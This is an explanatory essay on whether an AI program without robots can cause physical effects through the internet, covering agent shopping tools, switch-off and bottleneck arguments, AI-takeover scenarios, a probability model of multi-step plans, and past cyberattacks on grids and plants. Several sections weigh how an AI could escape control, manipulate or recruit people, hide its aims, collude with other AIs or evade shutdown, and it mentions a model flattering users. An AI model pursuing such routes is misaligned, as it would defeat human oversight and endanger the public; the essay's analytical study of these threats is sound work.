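# Whether a program confined to a computer can affect the physical world through the internet

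## What is in dispute, and how a program's output becomes a physical event

An artificial intelligence (AI) program is software that runs on a computer, taking in data and putting out data. Unless someone connects it to a robot, it has no body to lift, cut or carry things with. People disagree about how much that matters. Some think a program without robots can do little to the physical world, and that its owners can switch it off if it misbehaves. Others think an internet connection makes up for the missing body, because people and machines elsewhere will act on what the program sends.

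People who disagree about this often conflate three questions: whether software can cause physical effects at all, how large and reliable those effects are, and whether anyone can stop them. Showing that a program can get a parcel delivered does not show that it can wreck a power grid, or that nobody could have intervened.

### The competing claims

*Thoughts on AI "escaping the box"* (2024), a post on a personal blog, sets out the sceptical view before disputing it. Sceptics argue that AI is electrical signals in wires, with no hands, feet or wheels, that people run the power plants, and that "we could always just turn it off."

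The bottleneck claim is that lacking robots sharply limits what an AI can do to the physical world. Software can have physical effects under a sensible version of this claim, but every effect passes through an intermediary, a person or machine that turns the program's messages into a physical change, and intermediaries are slow, cost money and can refuse. The economics blogger Noah Smith gave a cruder version in the Noahpinion post *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), where he wrote of language models that "All they do is talk". In a 2026 revision that Asia Times republished, he conceded that he had overlooked their ability to write code, but he still expects AI to need humans as its physical agents for years. The revised claim is better because it can hold even when programs do more than talk.

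The switch-off claim is that people can end an AI's effects by stopping the computer it runs on. The usual argument for it is strong. A program that is not running computes nothing, computers need electricity, and humans control both the computers and the power supply. Companies also routinely retire models.

A third view, opposed to both, is that an internet connection is enough. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could pay, blackmail, trick or simply ask people for help, do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a keyboard, and take over robots where they exist. On this view, the program's causal reach (the physical changes it can bring about, including through people and machines it does not own) is very wide. The page also discusses GPT-4o, a chatbot model that tended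 to flatter its users. OpenAI was able to turn it off, but then had to deal with the large number of users who had been affected by it and demanded it back.

The bottleneck claim and the switch-off claim are logically independent, though they are usually made together. The essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023) describes newcomers to the debate as fixated on computers' lack of arms and legs, under the heading "Just turn the computer off, bro". A system that ran all the orders and machines of a large manufacturer from a single data centre could move thousands of tonnes a day, yet one person at the circuit breaker could stop it. A language model on a hundred thousand home computers, with nothing attached to it that can act, could do little except write, but nobody could recall every copy. Evidence of wide reach therefore does not refute the switch-off claim, nor does a working off switch show that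 the reach was narrow.

### Weights, computers and tools

Whether someone can switch off an AI program depends on which part of it they mean. The most basic part is a file of numbers, called the weights, which developers produce by training. The file does nothing until a computer loads it and does arithmetic with the numbers to turn incoming text into outgoing text. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can do this. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and run (an open-weight model), while others keep the file and sell access.

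A language model by itself only produces text. To make it act, a programmer connects it to ordinary software and gives it a list of tools, such as "search the web" or "send an email". *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own". The model writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details. Other software reads the request, performs the operation and returns the result to the model as text. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit.

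An AI agent is a language model run in a loop like this, with tools that let it act, such as a browser, an email account or a means of payment. The programmer Simon Willison settled on nearly the same definition in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025). He had avoided the word for years because everyone seemed to mean something different by it.

The largest models need more memory than an ordinary desktop has, so companies run them in data centres and users reach them over the internet. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes an application that sends a prompt to the remote model, receives a tool call, executes the call itself and sends the result back in a second request. Some tools run on the model provider's servers instead. Anthropic runs web searches this way, and a single request can trigger several searches before any answer comes back.

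A laptop may hold the agent's loop, files and passwords while the model's weights sit in a data centre hundreds of miles away. Closing the laptop ends the agent's task if the loop is running there, but the model continues to serve other users. Cutting power to the data centre interrupts many tasks at once, though the company may run the same model at other sites. Someone who only wants the agent to stop spending money can cancel the payment card without shutting down any computer.

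### One parcel, step by step

Suppose a person asks an agent to order a kettle. Companies already sell this service. In November 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet to a limited number of US subscribers. Personal agents called Dots use it to shop with the subscriber's card, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*.

The model only outputs text. The Paypers' *Shopify lets AI agents complete checkout via WebMCP* lists three tools that an agent in the buyer's browser can call on shops that use the e-commerce platform Shopify: `get_checkout` reads the order form, `update_checkout` changes details such as the address, and `complete_checkout` places the order. When the model outputs a call to `complete_checkout`, nothing outside a computer has changed yet. The surrounding software may never carry out the call, because its programmer left that tool off the list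 of tools it can run or made it require confirmation. The model may also have already chosen the wrong product.

ChatGPT Wallet then shows the buyer the items and the total, and the buyer approves the purchase with a fingerprint or Face ID. Companies can change this check, and they are starting to loosen it. According to the Polish article *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, Walmart has announced that customers will approve each agent purchase by default but may let an agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart may still ask for approval below the limit. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports a survey by the identity-management company Okta in which 31% of respondents said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without review and 67% said they were unlikely to.

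The shop can also decline an order. OpenAI's *Key concepts* describes a procedure in which the merchant validates the order, works out delivery and tax, checks payment and risk signals, charges the customer and then accepts or declines. Some shops refuse all agents. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, and *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, names eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's among other firms that restrict or block agents. Amazon has also sued the start-up Perplexity, alleging that its shopping agent concealed what it was. If the allegation is right, it shows a weakness in blocking agents, which works only when the shop can tell an agent from a customer.

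Payment uses a token in place of the card number, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real number. The card issuer can still decline the payment. The agent gives the merchant the delivery address.

Every step so far has been an exchange of data. Next, a worker or a machine takes a kettle off a shelf, and a courier drives it across town. If the delivery succeeds, an object has moved several miles because a language model produced a few lines of text. It may not succeed, since the kettle may be out of stock, the packer may notice that four hundred kettles are going to one flat, or the courier may drop the box or fail to find the door. Neither the packer nor the courier needs to know that software placed the order, and they have little reason to ask.

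Agents do not shop reliably. Visa had 22 models from twelve developers attempt shopping tasks, and the agents failed in about 43% of attempts, according to Realtid. In more than half of the failures, or over a fifth of all attempts, the agent bought something that did not match the request. In a live shop, a wrong purchase would still have physical effects, because the warehouse would process it like any other order. The volume is small so far. Bain & Company estimates that agents account for 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions.

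Buyer approval, risk scoring and card authorisation are meant to protect somebody's money, and ordinarily none of them involves checking what the kettle will be used for.

The effect of switching off the agent depends a good deal on timing. Before the tool call goes out, stopping the agent stops the order. Once the merchant has accepted, the order is on the merchant's computers, and the kettle will arrive whether or not the agent still exists, unless somebody cancels with the shop or turns the courier away. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* leaves refunds and chargebacks to the merchant, but a refund only returns the money, and a second courier has to take the kettle back. The switch-off claim is therefore quite secure when applied to the program itself, but it weakens with each step of the process the program has started.

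One reader of *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argued that an AI's intelligence matters much less if humans keep control of the dangerous equipment it could act through, such as robot factories, drones and plants that could make viruses. The reader acknowledged that an AI might be persuasive enough to defeat that control, or that nobody might identify the dangerous equipment in time.

### Four channels

A shop is one of several kinds of intermediary. Sorting them by what the program deals with directly is useful because each kind can block a request in a different way.

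Networked equipment can act on messages without a person approving each one. Examples include door locks, robots and industrial control systems, the computers that operate pumps, valves, turbines and circuit breakers. Smith argues in Asia Times that because nearly every tractor and harvester in the developed world now runs on software, anyone who can push a bad update could in principle halt the food supply. The program must get access from the owner or break in, and operators may notice the equipment malfunctioning and shut it down by hand.

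Paid workers can do things that no networked machine can do and no shop offers, such as photographing a particular building or collecting a key. Their judgement is useful to whoever hires them, but it can also lead them to ask questions, quit or call the police.

People can also be persuaded to act without pay, through a request, a lie, a threat or an emotional attachment. How far text alone can persuade them is in dispute. Replies to readers on Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, give reasons for doubt: people are easiest to persuade face to face and by someone they trust, an AI starts with no friends, and a company whose staff all get oddly specific questions from a stranger will probably warn them. A reader answered that large organisations are hardly immune to phishing. The attachment some users formed to GPT-4o also weakens the case for doubt, since they had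 never met it in person.

Firms that fill orders differ from paid individuals in that they work from a price list and a procedure. Nobody at the kettle shop decides afresh whether to deal with this customer. That makes a firm quick and predictable, and it also means that the firm can screen every order by one rule and refuse a whole class of buyers overnight, as Amazon did. (The packer is a paid person, of course, but the shop does the paying, and the program never deals with the packer.)

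### Three strengths of effect

The weakest reading of "an AI can affect the physical world" is that it can have some physical effect beyond its own computer. The kettle example shows that this is true, so a bottleneck claim that denied it would be false.

A large or lasting effect is harm or change that reaches many people or that they cannot quickly undo. A program could try to cause one by repeating a small act, but a thousand kettles take a thousand payments, and somebody would notice. It could also find a place where a small input has a large output, as with the tractor update. The need for physical work also limits how quickly a program can cause such effects. Understanding AI gives the example of a rocket, which a million fast AIs might design very quickly but somebody would still have to build and test. One reader objected that past test data and better simulation can greatly reduce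 the number of tests, perhaps enough for an AI to outmanoeuvre people.

The most demanding version of the claim is that a program could affect the physical world without human cooperation. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a conversation between Lee and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI joined to mines, factories, chip plants and robots so that it can maintain and expand itself without human labour, mental or physical. Her test is whether the system would keep growing if every human died of a plague. She regards this as a late milestone and proposes weaker ones, graded by how many people the system still needs and how skilled they must be. In one, a thousand unskilled people, wearing cameras and earpieces and following instructions, sustain a population of AIs. Lee thinks the number would be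 more like tens of millions, because if a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

"Cooperation" here means labour, which people can supply without giving informed consent. The courier who delivered the kettle, for example, did not know what had ordered it. An AI's dependence on human labour restrains it only to the extent that the people involved can find out what they are part of, and are then willing and able to stop.

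## The arguments for and against broad causal reach

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think an AI's lack of a body hardly matters. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They conclude that a superintelligent AI, meaning one that outthinks humanity as a whole, would kill everyone. That conclusion depends on more than physical reach. For example, the AI's goals must also conflict with human survival. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists as a separate premise that superhuman systems could take control of the future from people. Separating the premises is useful because a person might grant that AIs could do enormous damage and still expect them to have decent goals.

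### The case for reach

The argument comes apart into four premises:

1. An AI with an internet connection can do whatever a capable person can do from a computer.
2. From a computer, a person can get physical work done far away, through other people and through machines.
3. Companies and users will give AIs the access they need for this.
4. AIs will eventually do it far better than any one person, because they are more skilled or because there are so many of them.

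The first three premises imply only that AIs will have some physical effects, which the kettle order already showed. The conclusion that these effects will be large depends on the fourth premise.

A reader of Understanding AI supported the second premise from experience. The reader could earn money at remote jobs and use it to hire people in cities the reader would never visit. This comparison is fair for small effects but a little generous to the AI, because a remote worker has a legal name, a bank account and a work history, and can sign a lease. An AI has to borrow these from somebody or forge them. Another reader thought a program might not need to recruit anyone, because millions of people already take directions from software. Workers in an Amazon warehouse follow the system's instructions on what to pick and pack, so an AI that had taken over the system could send any product anywhere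 without their noticing, and one that had taken over Google Maps could jam a city's roads.

*If Anyone Builds It* compares an AI on its owner's servers to the crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison does show that a person who can only pass messages can still run a business and order killings. But a crime boss usually built the gang before going to prison. His subordinates obey him partly because other subordinates will hurt them if they don't, and an AI would start without any such organisation. A closer parallel would be a prisoner who arrived knowing nobody and recruited a gang by letter, which is much harder.

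Sceptics used to resist the third premise, saying that nobody would be stupid enough to let a powerful AI affect the world except through a few well-trained gatekeepers. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that developers could easily make an AI harmless by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete, but then nobody could use it to cure cancer. In practice, companies connect their models to the internet and to people's email because connected models make more money. The premise has largely proved correct. Shops, for example, now build checkouts for AI agents.

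Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that any channel that gives an AI enough influence to be useful gives it enough to be dangerous, even if a careful company lets it talk to only one person, Alice. If the company hopes to get miraculous new technology through her, Alice will have to carry out many steps that she does not fully understand, because the point is to build things that no human could build alone. The AI can then act in the physical world through Alice without talking her into anything against her will. They believe a sufficiently smart AI probably could do that too. Yudkowsky reports winning a $20 bet by playing the AI in a private chat and persuading a gatekeeper to let him out, but this is weak evidence about programs because a human played the AI.

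This argument is convincing for inventions that no human can check, but less so for work that people can check without understanding how the AI came up with it. If Alice asks for a mathematical proof and a simple program verifies it line by line, she gets something valuable while giving the AI very little influence over her physical actions. An AI's usefulness and its causal reach tend to increase together, but its owner has some choice about how far to increase them.

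In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the fourth premise by appealing to an AI's skill. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarises the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. Bostrom imagines a system with "cognitive superpowers" that improves its own design, hacks software across the world, manipulates people, makes money quickly, and plans well enough to avoid any attempt that people could detect and stop. It also develops weapons that are cheap and quick to build yet strong enough to overpower armies. Opponents dispute the weapons most, since someone has to obtain the materials and build them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a smart enough AI could take over robots and get more out of them, because today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. They also suggest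 that it might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory, and no robots.

Karnofsky's own argument relies on the number of AIs and does not require superintelligence. He supposes that around 2036 a company trains an AI that can do anything a human can do by working remotely. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the company could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and multiply. He argues that if we would worry about an equally large and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, we should also worry about the AIs.

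He assumes that the AIs would work together against people. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this depends on fluid, perhaps superhuman, coordination across the whole population. The objection matters a lot, because if several hundred million AIs each did their own remote job, they would be just a labour market.

### The case for a bottleneck

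Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, has opposed this argument since 2023, though he expects AI to progress fast over the next decade. In a passage that a reader quoted on Understanding AI, he wrote that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. He also argues that intelligence cannot replace what he calls "perspiration", meaning experiments and other interactions with the physical world, such as rocket tests, which even a million fast AIs would have to wait for.

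In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the 2025 book for Understanding AI, Lee gives another reason why the tests are unavoidable. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow AI models rather than crafting them, and so cannot predict how they will behave. They compare this to evolution, where you could not predict a specific result such as a peacock's tail "no matter how clever you are". They also guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to work out how DNA works, and could then design new life forms to serve its purposes. Lee thinks these claims conflict. If living things are too complex to predict, an AI that designs them will be surprised too, and will have to run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong. He makes the same argument about battles and elections.

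Lee identifies a real tension, but perhaps a smaller one than he suggests. Predicting what an uncontrolled process will produce is harder than finding one design that works. An engineer who cannot predict the weather can still design a roof that holds up in nearly all of it. An AI could likewise avoid designs whose behaviour it could not foresee, though no one knows how many useful designs that would leave it with in biology.

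Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the bottleneck in economic terms in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. In the passage that Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) reproduces, he proposes to treat intelligence the same way, by asking which other factors become limiting when intelligence is very high. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive simulator based on the essay, lists five:

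- experiments take real time;
- some problems need data that nobody has yet;
- some systems are intrinsically complex;
- people may resist, or the work may be impossible without them;
- physical laws set hard limits.

Amodei's argument gives the sceptics only limited support, though. He finds it implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, and he accepts the second premise of the case for reach, since he expects AIs to make things happen in the real world, "including by directing or assisting teams of humans". His five factors limit how fast an AI can get results, which protects people only if they use the extra time to notice and intervene.

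Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They consider AI a normal technology, a term they apply even to electricity and the internet, and see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, and argue that people can restrict its power even as its capability grows. They also expect AI to spread slowly, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it and are most cautious where mistakes are dangerous.

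*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that gradual effects do not make a technology continuous with earlier ones, since the effects may be gradual only at first. Slow adoption also limits only the access that owners grant. If a water company takes ten years to approve an AI for its pumps, that delay does not stop another program from breaking into the system that controls them.

### How the two sides answer each other

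One dispute is over whether simulation can replace physical experiments. A commenter on Understanding AI told Lee that physical testing is only a shortcut for people who lack the computing power to simulate everything. Lee answered that every simulation simplifies, and that only a physical test can show whether the simplifications were right. A supplier might also misstate the properties of a part, so that the real rocket differs from the simulated one. One commenter replied that engineers simulate skyscrapers instead of building prototypes to see whether they collapse, and get even new designs right the first time. This commenter also found it odd that planning could cut the number of tests to one but never to zero.

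*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Jakub Kraus, 2025) summarises a similar answer from Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that a superintelligence would simulate what it could, learn all it could from existing data, build in wide margins for what it still did not know, and use its first experiments to make faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up the work a great deal, but he doubts that it would make microscopic self-replicating factories easy, particularly for an AI only moderately smarter than people. In the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a critic of Amodei asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around the bottlenecks he describes. That is a good question, but nobody can be confident that such a way exists either.

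Skyscrapers seem a weak precedent for new technology. Engineers get them right the first time because they have more than a century of buildings to learn from and stay close to designs that have worked. An AI that did the same would need few tests, but it would mostly make things people already know how to make. The need for experiments is therefore a serious obstacle to unprecedented technology but only a minor one to familiar kinds of damage.

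Even familiar things take materials and labour to make, and Lee's reply to Karnofsky on Understanding AI argues that AIs would struggle to obtain these secretly. Lee imagines AIs that have a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million office workers, and want to build an army. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. The staff will work out that they are making killer robots, and some of them will tell the government. On a deserted Pacific island, the AIs would first have to build ports and airports, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could make plenty of small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. Karnofsky had anticipated part of this objection in Cold Takes. In his scenario, human allies buy the property so that it belongs to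 people on paper, and he expects the AIs' purpose to stay ambiguous until their base is too strong for anyone to attack lightly. This would help with the permit but do little to stop the staff from discovering and reporting what they were building.

Lee's objection does not apply to the route through two assistants in a biology laboratory, which needs no factory or port. But that route depends on new biology, where the need for experiments is most limiting. It is the easiest route to hide and needs the most new science, while the routes that need the least are the hardest to hide. Defenders of broad reach sometimes switch between the two kinds of route when either is criticized, but they need to show that a single route survives both objections.

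*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which an AI first takes power in one country with human cooperation, perhaps as adviser to a politician who wins an election. It then builds robots there and uses them, along with biological and nuclear weapons, against everyone else. Lee's objection loses much of its force here, because an AI that controls the government would not have to hide its factories from planning officials. The main difficulty is then the first step, since taking over a country is itself an enormous effect that needs explaining.

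Lee also objects that an AI would start at a disadvantage, because governments and large companies already hold the resources. Chess, where computers have long beaten everyone, is different because both players begin with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. The physicists of the Manhattan Project were cleverer than Roosevelt and Truman, but ended the war with no great political power. A commenter on Lee's site compared the arrival of AI to the arrival of Europeans in North America, and got the reply that Europeans without their guns and tools would have needed decades to make more.

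People would also have AIs of their own, just as someone who is losing to a chess program can run a second copy and play its moves. Lee asks whether the best AI will be much smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to steer the second-best AI either, and that the AIs might collude and leave people out. Kraus thinks that steering AIs may be easier than the pair believe, and that imperfect steering might be enough to prevent widespread collusion. This part of the case for broad reach therefore depends on the AIs' goals, because one AI's broad reach is far less alarming if the others are loyal.

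The two sides are closest on what AIs should control. When the reader raised the Amazon warehouse and Google Maps, Lee called them good examples but could not see how anyone would get from traffic jams to taking over the world. He readily agreed that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned on them. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure, but admits that people may lack the discipline. One commenter pointed out how much this concedes and how much productivity might be lost. Lee's bottleneck depends partly on how factories and rockets work, and partly on people continuing to keep AI away from key infrastructure.

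### Whether an effect that runs through a person is the program's own

Suppose an AI asks Alice to collect a key from an office across town, and she thinks it over and goes. A sceptic may say that Alice moved the key and the AI only asked her to.

The philosopher James Woodward developed a way to test such claims in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X is a cause of Y if changing X, while interfering with nothing else that affects Y, would change Y or make it more or less likely. Philosophers call this an interventionist account. To apply it, imagine deleting the AI's message before Alice reads it and leaving everything else alone. If she then stays at home and the key stays where it is, the message was a cause of the key's moving. It makes no difference that she deliberated or that she could have refused. (If she was going to fetch the key anyway, the answer changes, and cases with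 a backup cause need a more careful version of the test.)

Most effects have several causes, so the AI's message is rarely the only one. If a user told the AI exactly which key to get and whom to ask, the details of what happened depend on the user's words, and the AI did little more than relay them. If the user said only "make me some money", and the AI decided to get the key and to ask Alice, the details depend on the AI. The user's request was a cause in both cases, but the effect is much more the AI's own in the second.

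Woodward's later work also distinguishes stable causal relationships, which hold under many different conditions, from unstable ones. A correct code opens a working electronic lock on almost any day, but a message to Alice may work on Tuesday and fail on Wednesday because her sister has warned her about scams. This distinction improves the bottleneck claim. Its defenders can accept that a program causes what people do at its request, but argue that it does so unreliably and that a plan involving many people can fail because of any one of them.

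Lawyers often set the limits of causation elsewhere. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that in ordinary speech and in the courts, a second person's free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the causal chain from the first person if it is intended to bring about the harm. If a man leaves a ladder out and a burglar uses it, people say the burglar caused the loss. Hart and Honoré treated persuasion as a relation separate from causation, in which one person gives another a reason to act, and they thought the persuader could still be liable.

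Under their distinction, a person who helps an AI breaks the causal chain only by making a free and informed choice. A courier who does not know what is in the box does not make an informed choice, and a clerk who gives in to blackmail does not make a free one, so neither breaks the chain. A well-paid accomplice who knows the whole plan and wants it to succeed does break the chain. By this standard, harm done through ignorant or frightened people counts more clearly as the work of whoever directed them than harm done through willing ones.

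Hart and Honoré were writing about which people to hold responsible. A program can cause harm without being responsible for it, just as lightning can cause a fire. Responsibility may then fall on the developer, the user, Alice or nobody. It can also fall on someone who did not cause the harm, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. An estimate of causal reach depends only on what the program can cause, not on who is responsible. Alice's freedom still matters to that estimate, because someone who understands what she is doing can refuse.

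### Why the number of steps matters

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each arrow in a diagram leading from an AI failure to a catastrophe needs its own argument, because evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. A simple illustrative model, with invented numbers, shows how much the number of arrows matters.

A plan has *k* steps, all of which must work, and each works with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt therefore succeeds with probability *s* = *p*^*k*. After a failed attempt, people shut the program down for good with probability *d*. Otherwise it starts again from the first step. Let *E* be the probability that it eventually succeeds. It succeeds at the first attempt with probability *s*, and with probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*) it fails, survives and is back where it began. So

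*E* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)*E*, which gives *E* = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

| Chance each step works (*p*) | Steps (*k*) | Chance of shutdown after a failure (*d*) | First attempt succeeds (*s*) | Eventual success (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.3 | 35% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.3 | 61% | 84% |
| 0.99 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 34% |

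If every step of a plan must succeed and errors are independent, a program that gets 90% of steps right will complete a ten-step plan about 35% of the time and a fifty-step plan less than 1% of the time. Raising its reliability to 99% per step lets it complete the fifty-step plan about 60% of the time, but it will still complete a five-hundred-step plan less than 1% of the time. The same AI may therefore complete a small errand and fail at a long project, even if it is equally reliable at each step of both.

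Much of the dispute between Lee and his opponents is about these three quantities. Permits, ports and recruitment add steps. Suspicious employees make shutdown more likely, and the complexity of living things makes each step less reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a shorter plan, the one with two assistants and a laboratory, and with an AI that makes fewer mistakes. Karnofsky's hidden headquarters would lower *d*. As the last row shows, an unreliable program that people hardly ever catch does far better than one they catch three times in ten, because it can keep trying. Shutdown helps less against a reliable program. Even if people stopped it after every failure, the 99% program would complete the fifty-step plan 61% of the time, because it would often finish without failing.

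The program can also spend money to become more reliable without becoming more intelligent. If it hires two couriers for every delivery, and each succeeds 90% of the time, at least one will succeed 99% of the time. This assumes that the couriers fail for unrelated reasons. If a storm closed the road, both could fail together.

The model's weakest assumption is that each step succeeds or fails independently. Suppose nobody knows how capable the program is, and it is equally likely to get 99% of steps right or 81%. The average is still 90%, but the chance of completing the fifty-step plan with *d* = 0.3 rises from 1.7% to about 42%, because the better program usually succeeds and the worse one almost never does. Anyone who is unsure about an AI's ability and puts the average into the formula will therefore badly underestimate the danger. Shared weaknesses can also make the steps succeed or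 fail together. If every step depends on one false identity, the whole plan may work as long as the identity is accepted and fail when a bank checks it.

Attempts are not independent of each other either. People who have caught a program once will look harder the next time, but the program may have learned which lies work. Sienicki and Sienicki add that blocking one path does not show that the overall risk is low, since others may remain open. *d* also depends on which step failed. Nobody is alarmed when a kettle fails to arrive, but a laboratory may call the police if a stranger asks for something it should not sell.

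The formula also includes human intervention only after a failure, but people may stop a plan that is going well if someone at step twelve finds the order odd.

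## Cyberattacks that damaged or stopped physical equipment

A hacker who attacks a power station from another country has to work through machines that other people own, and a program without robots would have to do the same. Past cyberattacks are therefore the closest thing to a historical test of what such a program could do, although they don't show whether an AI could match the people who carried them out.

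Cyberattacks with physical consequences are uncommon. The security company Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*.

### Machines that broke

In a March 2007 test known as Aurora, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research site, deliberately wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by remote command. Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed* reports that the engine seized, the coupling broke and the laboratory scrapped the whole unit. The Department of Homeland Security spent about $2.8 million on the test, according to Computerworld's *New docs show DHS was more worried about critical infrastructure flaw*.

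The Aurora test is weaker evidence than the footage of the smoking generator suggests. The engineers had exclusive access to the machine, nobody was defending it, and they did not go through the internet. In Langner's *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014), the project lead recalls that those who understood the physics "knew we were out to destroy a generator", and that the test was partly meant to persuade officials without technical training. People still disagree about whether it was a malware demonstration. Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) argues that damaging the generator took no lines of code. The distinction matters for designing defences, but on either account an electronic command destroyed a heavy machine.

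Stuxnet did the same kind of damage inside a working plant. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and security researchers discovered it in 2010. It targeted Iran's Natanz plant, which enriches uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) noted that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual rate of breakage would explain. They inferred that Stuxnet could have been the cause. Iran published no damage report that would settle the question.

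A thousand centrifuges was about a ninth of those installed. Dawn reported that the same institute judged the effect significant, but Iran Times quotes the institute's finding that the worm did not stop or even delay the growth of Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Iran had lost roughly another thousand centrifuges to routine breakage. The damage from the worm may have mattered more than that comparison implies, because Iran had materials for perhaps 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in all, and after both kinds of loss it could have built only another 1,000 to 4,000.

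Natanz kept its control computers off the internet, so someone had to carry the worm in. Both of the best-known examples of software destroying machinery are therefore weak evidence about what a program can do over the internet.

A German case fits the question better but is less well documented. In its review of 2014, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security said intruders had entered a steelworks through its office network and reached the production systems. Controls failed one after another until staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly, which caused what the agency called massive damage. It said the intruders were highly skilled and knew the production process in detail. But it did not name the plant, state the cost or describe the repairs, and no outside investigator has publicly confirmed the account.

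An intruder at an Israeli food producer changed the settings of a refrigeration system and destroyed its compressors, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). Engineers spent most of a week reworking the whole system to fit the replacement compressors, which did not match the old ones. Profero, which handled the response, blames a group directed by the Iranian state.

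### Services that stopped

Most attacks have interrupted a service without breaking the machinery behind it. On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies, according to a joint investigation by SANS (a security training institute) and E-ISAC (the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre). CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that the US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers. Power returned after several hours, but a US investigation quoted in Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT confirms cyber intrusions behind Ukraine power outages* (2016) found all three companies still operating under constraints two months later.

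A second attack, in December 2016, shut down a transmission substation near Kyiv and left part of the city without power for about an hour. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable the equipment that protects the grid from faults, so that engineers would damage the grid when they restored power by hand, the usual method of recovery. That part of the attack failed. If he is right, the outage was short only because the attackers made errors.

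In January 2024, a cyberattack on a municipal heating company in Lviv, in western Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heating for almost two days in sub-zero weather, according to a July 2024 Dragos report that used information from Ukrainian security officials. Staff needed nearly all of that time to restore the system.

In April 2025, somebody opened a valve at a small dam at Risevatnet in western Norway. This released nearly 500 extra litres of water a second for about four hours, or roughly seven million litres in total. The riverbed could carry many times that flow, and nobody was hurt. The head of Norway's police security service blamed pro-Russian hackers.

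On 29 December 2025, during a spell of snowstorms, a cyberattack hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturer, and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, reported in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that the attackers ruined some of the wind and solar farms' control equipment and that grid operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating electricity. Security software blocked the attack at the heating plant.

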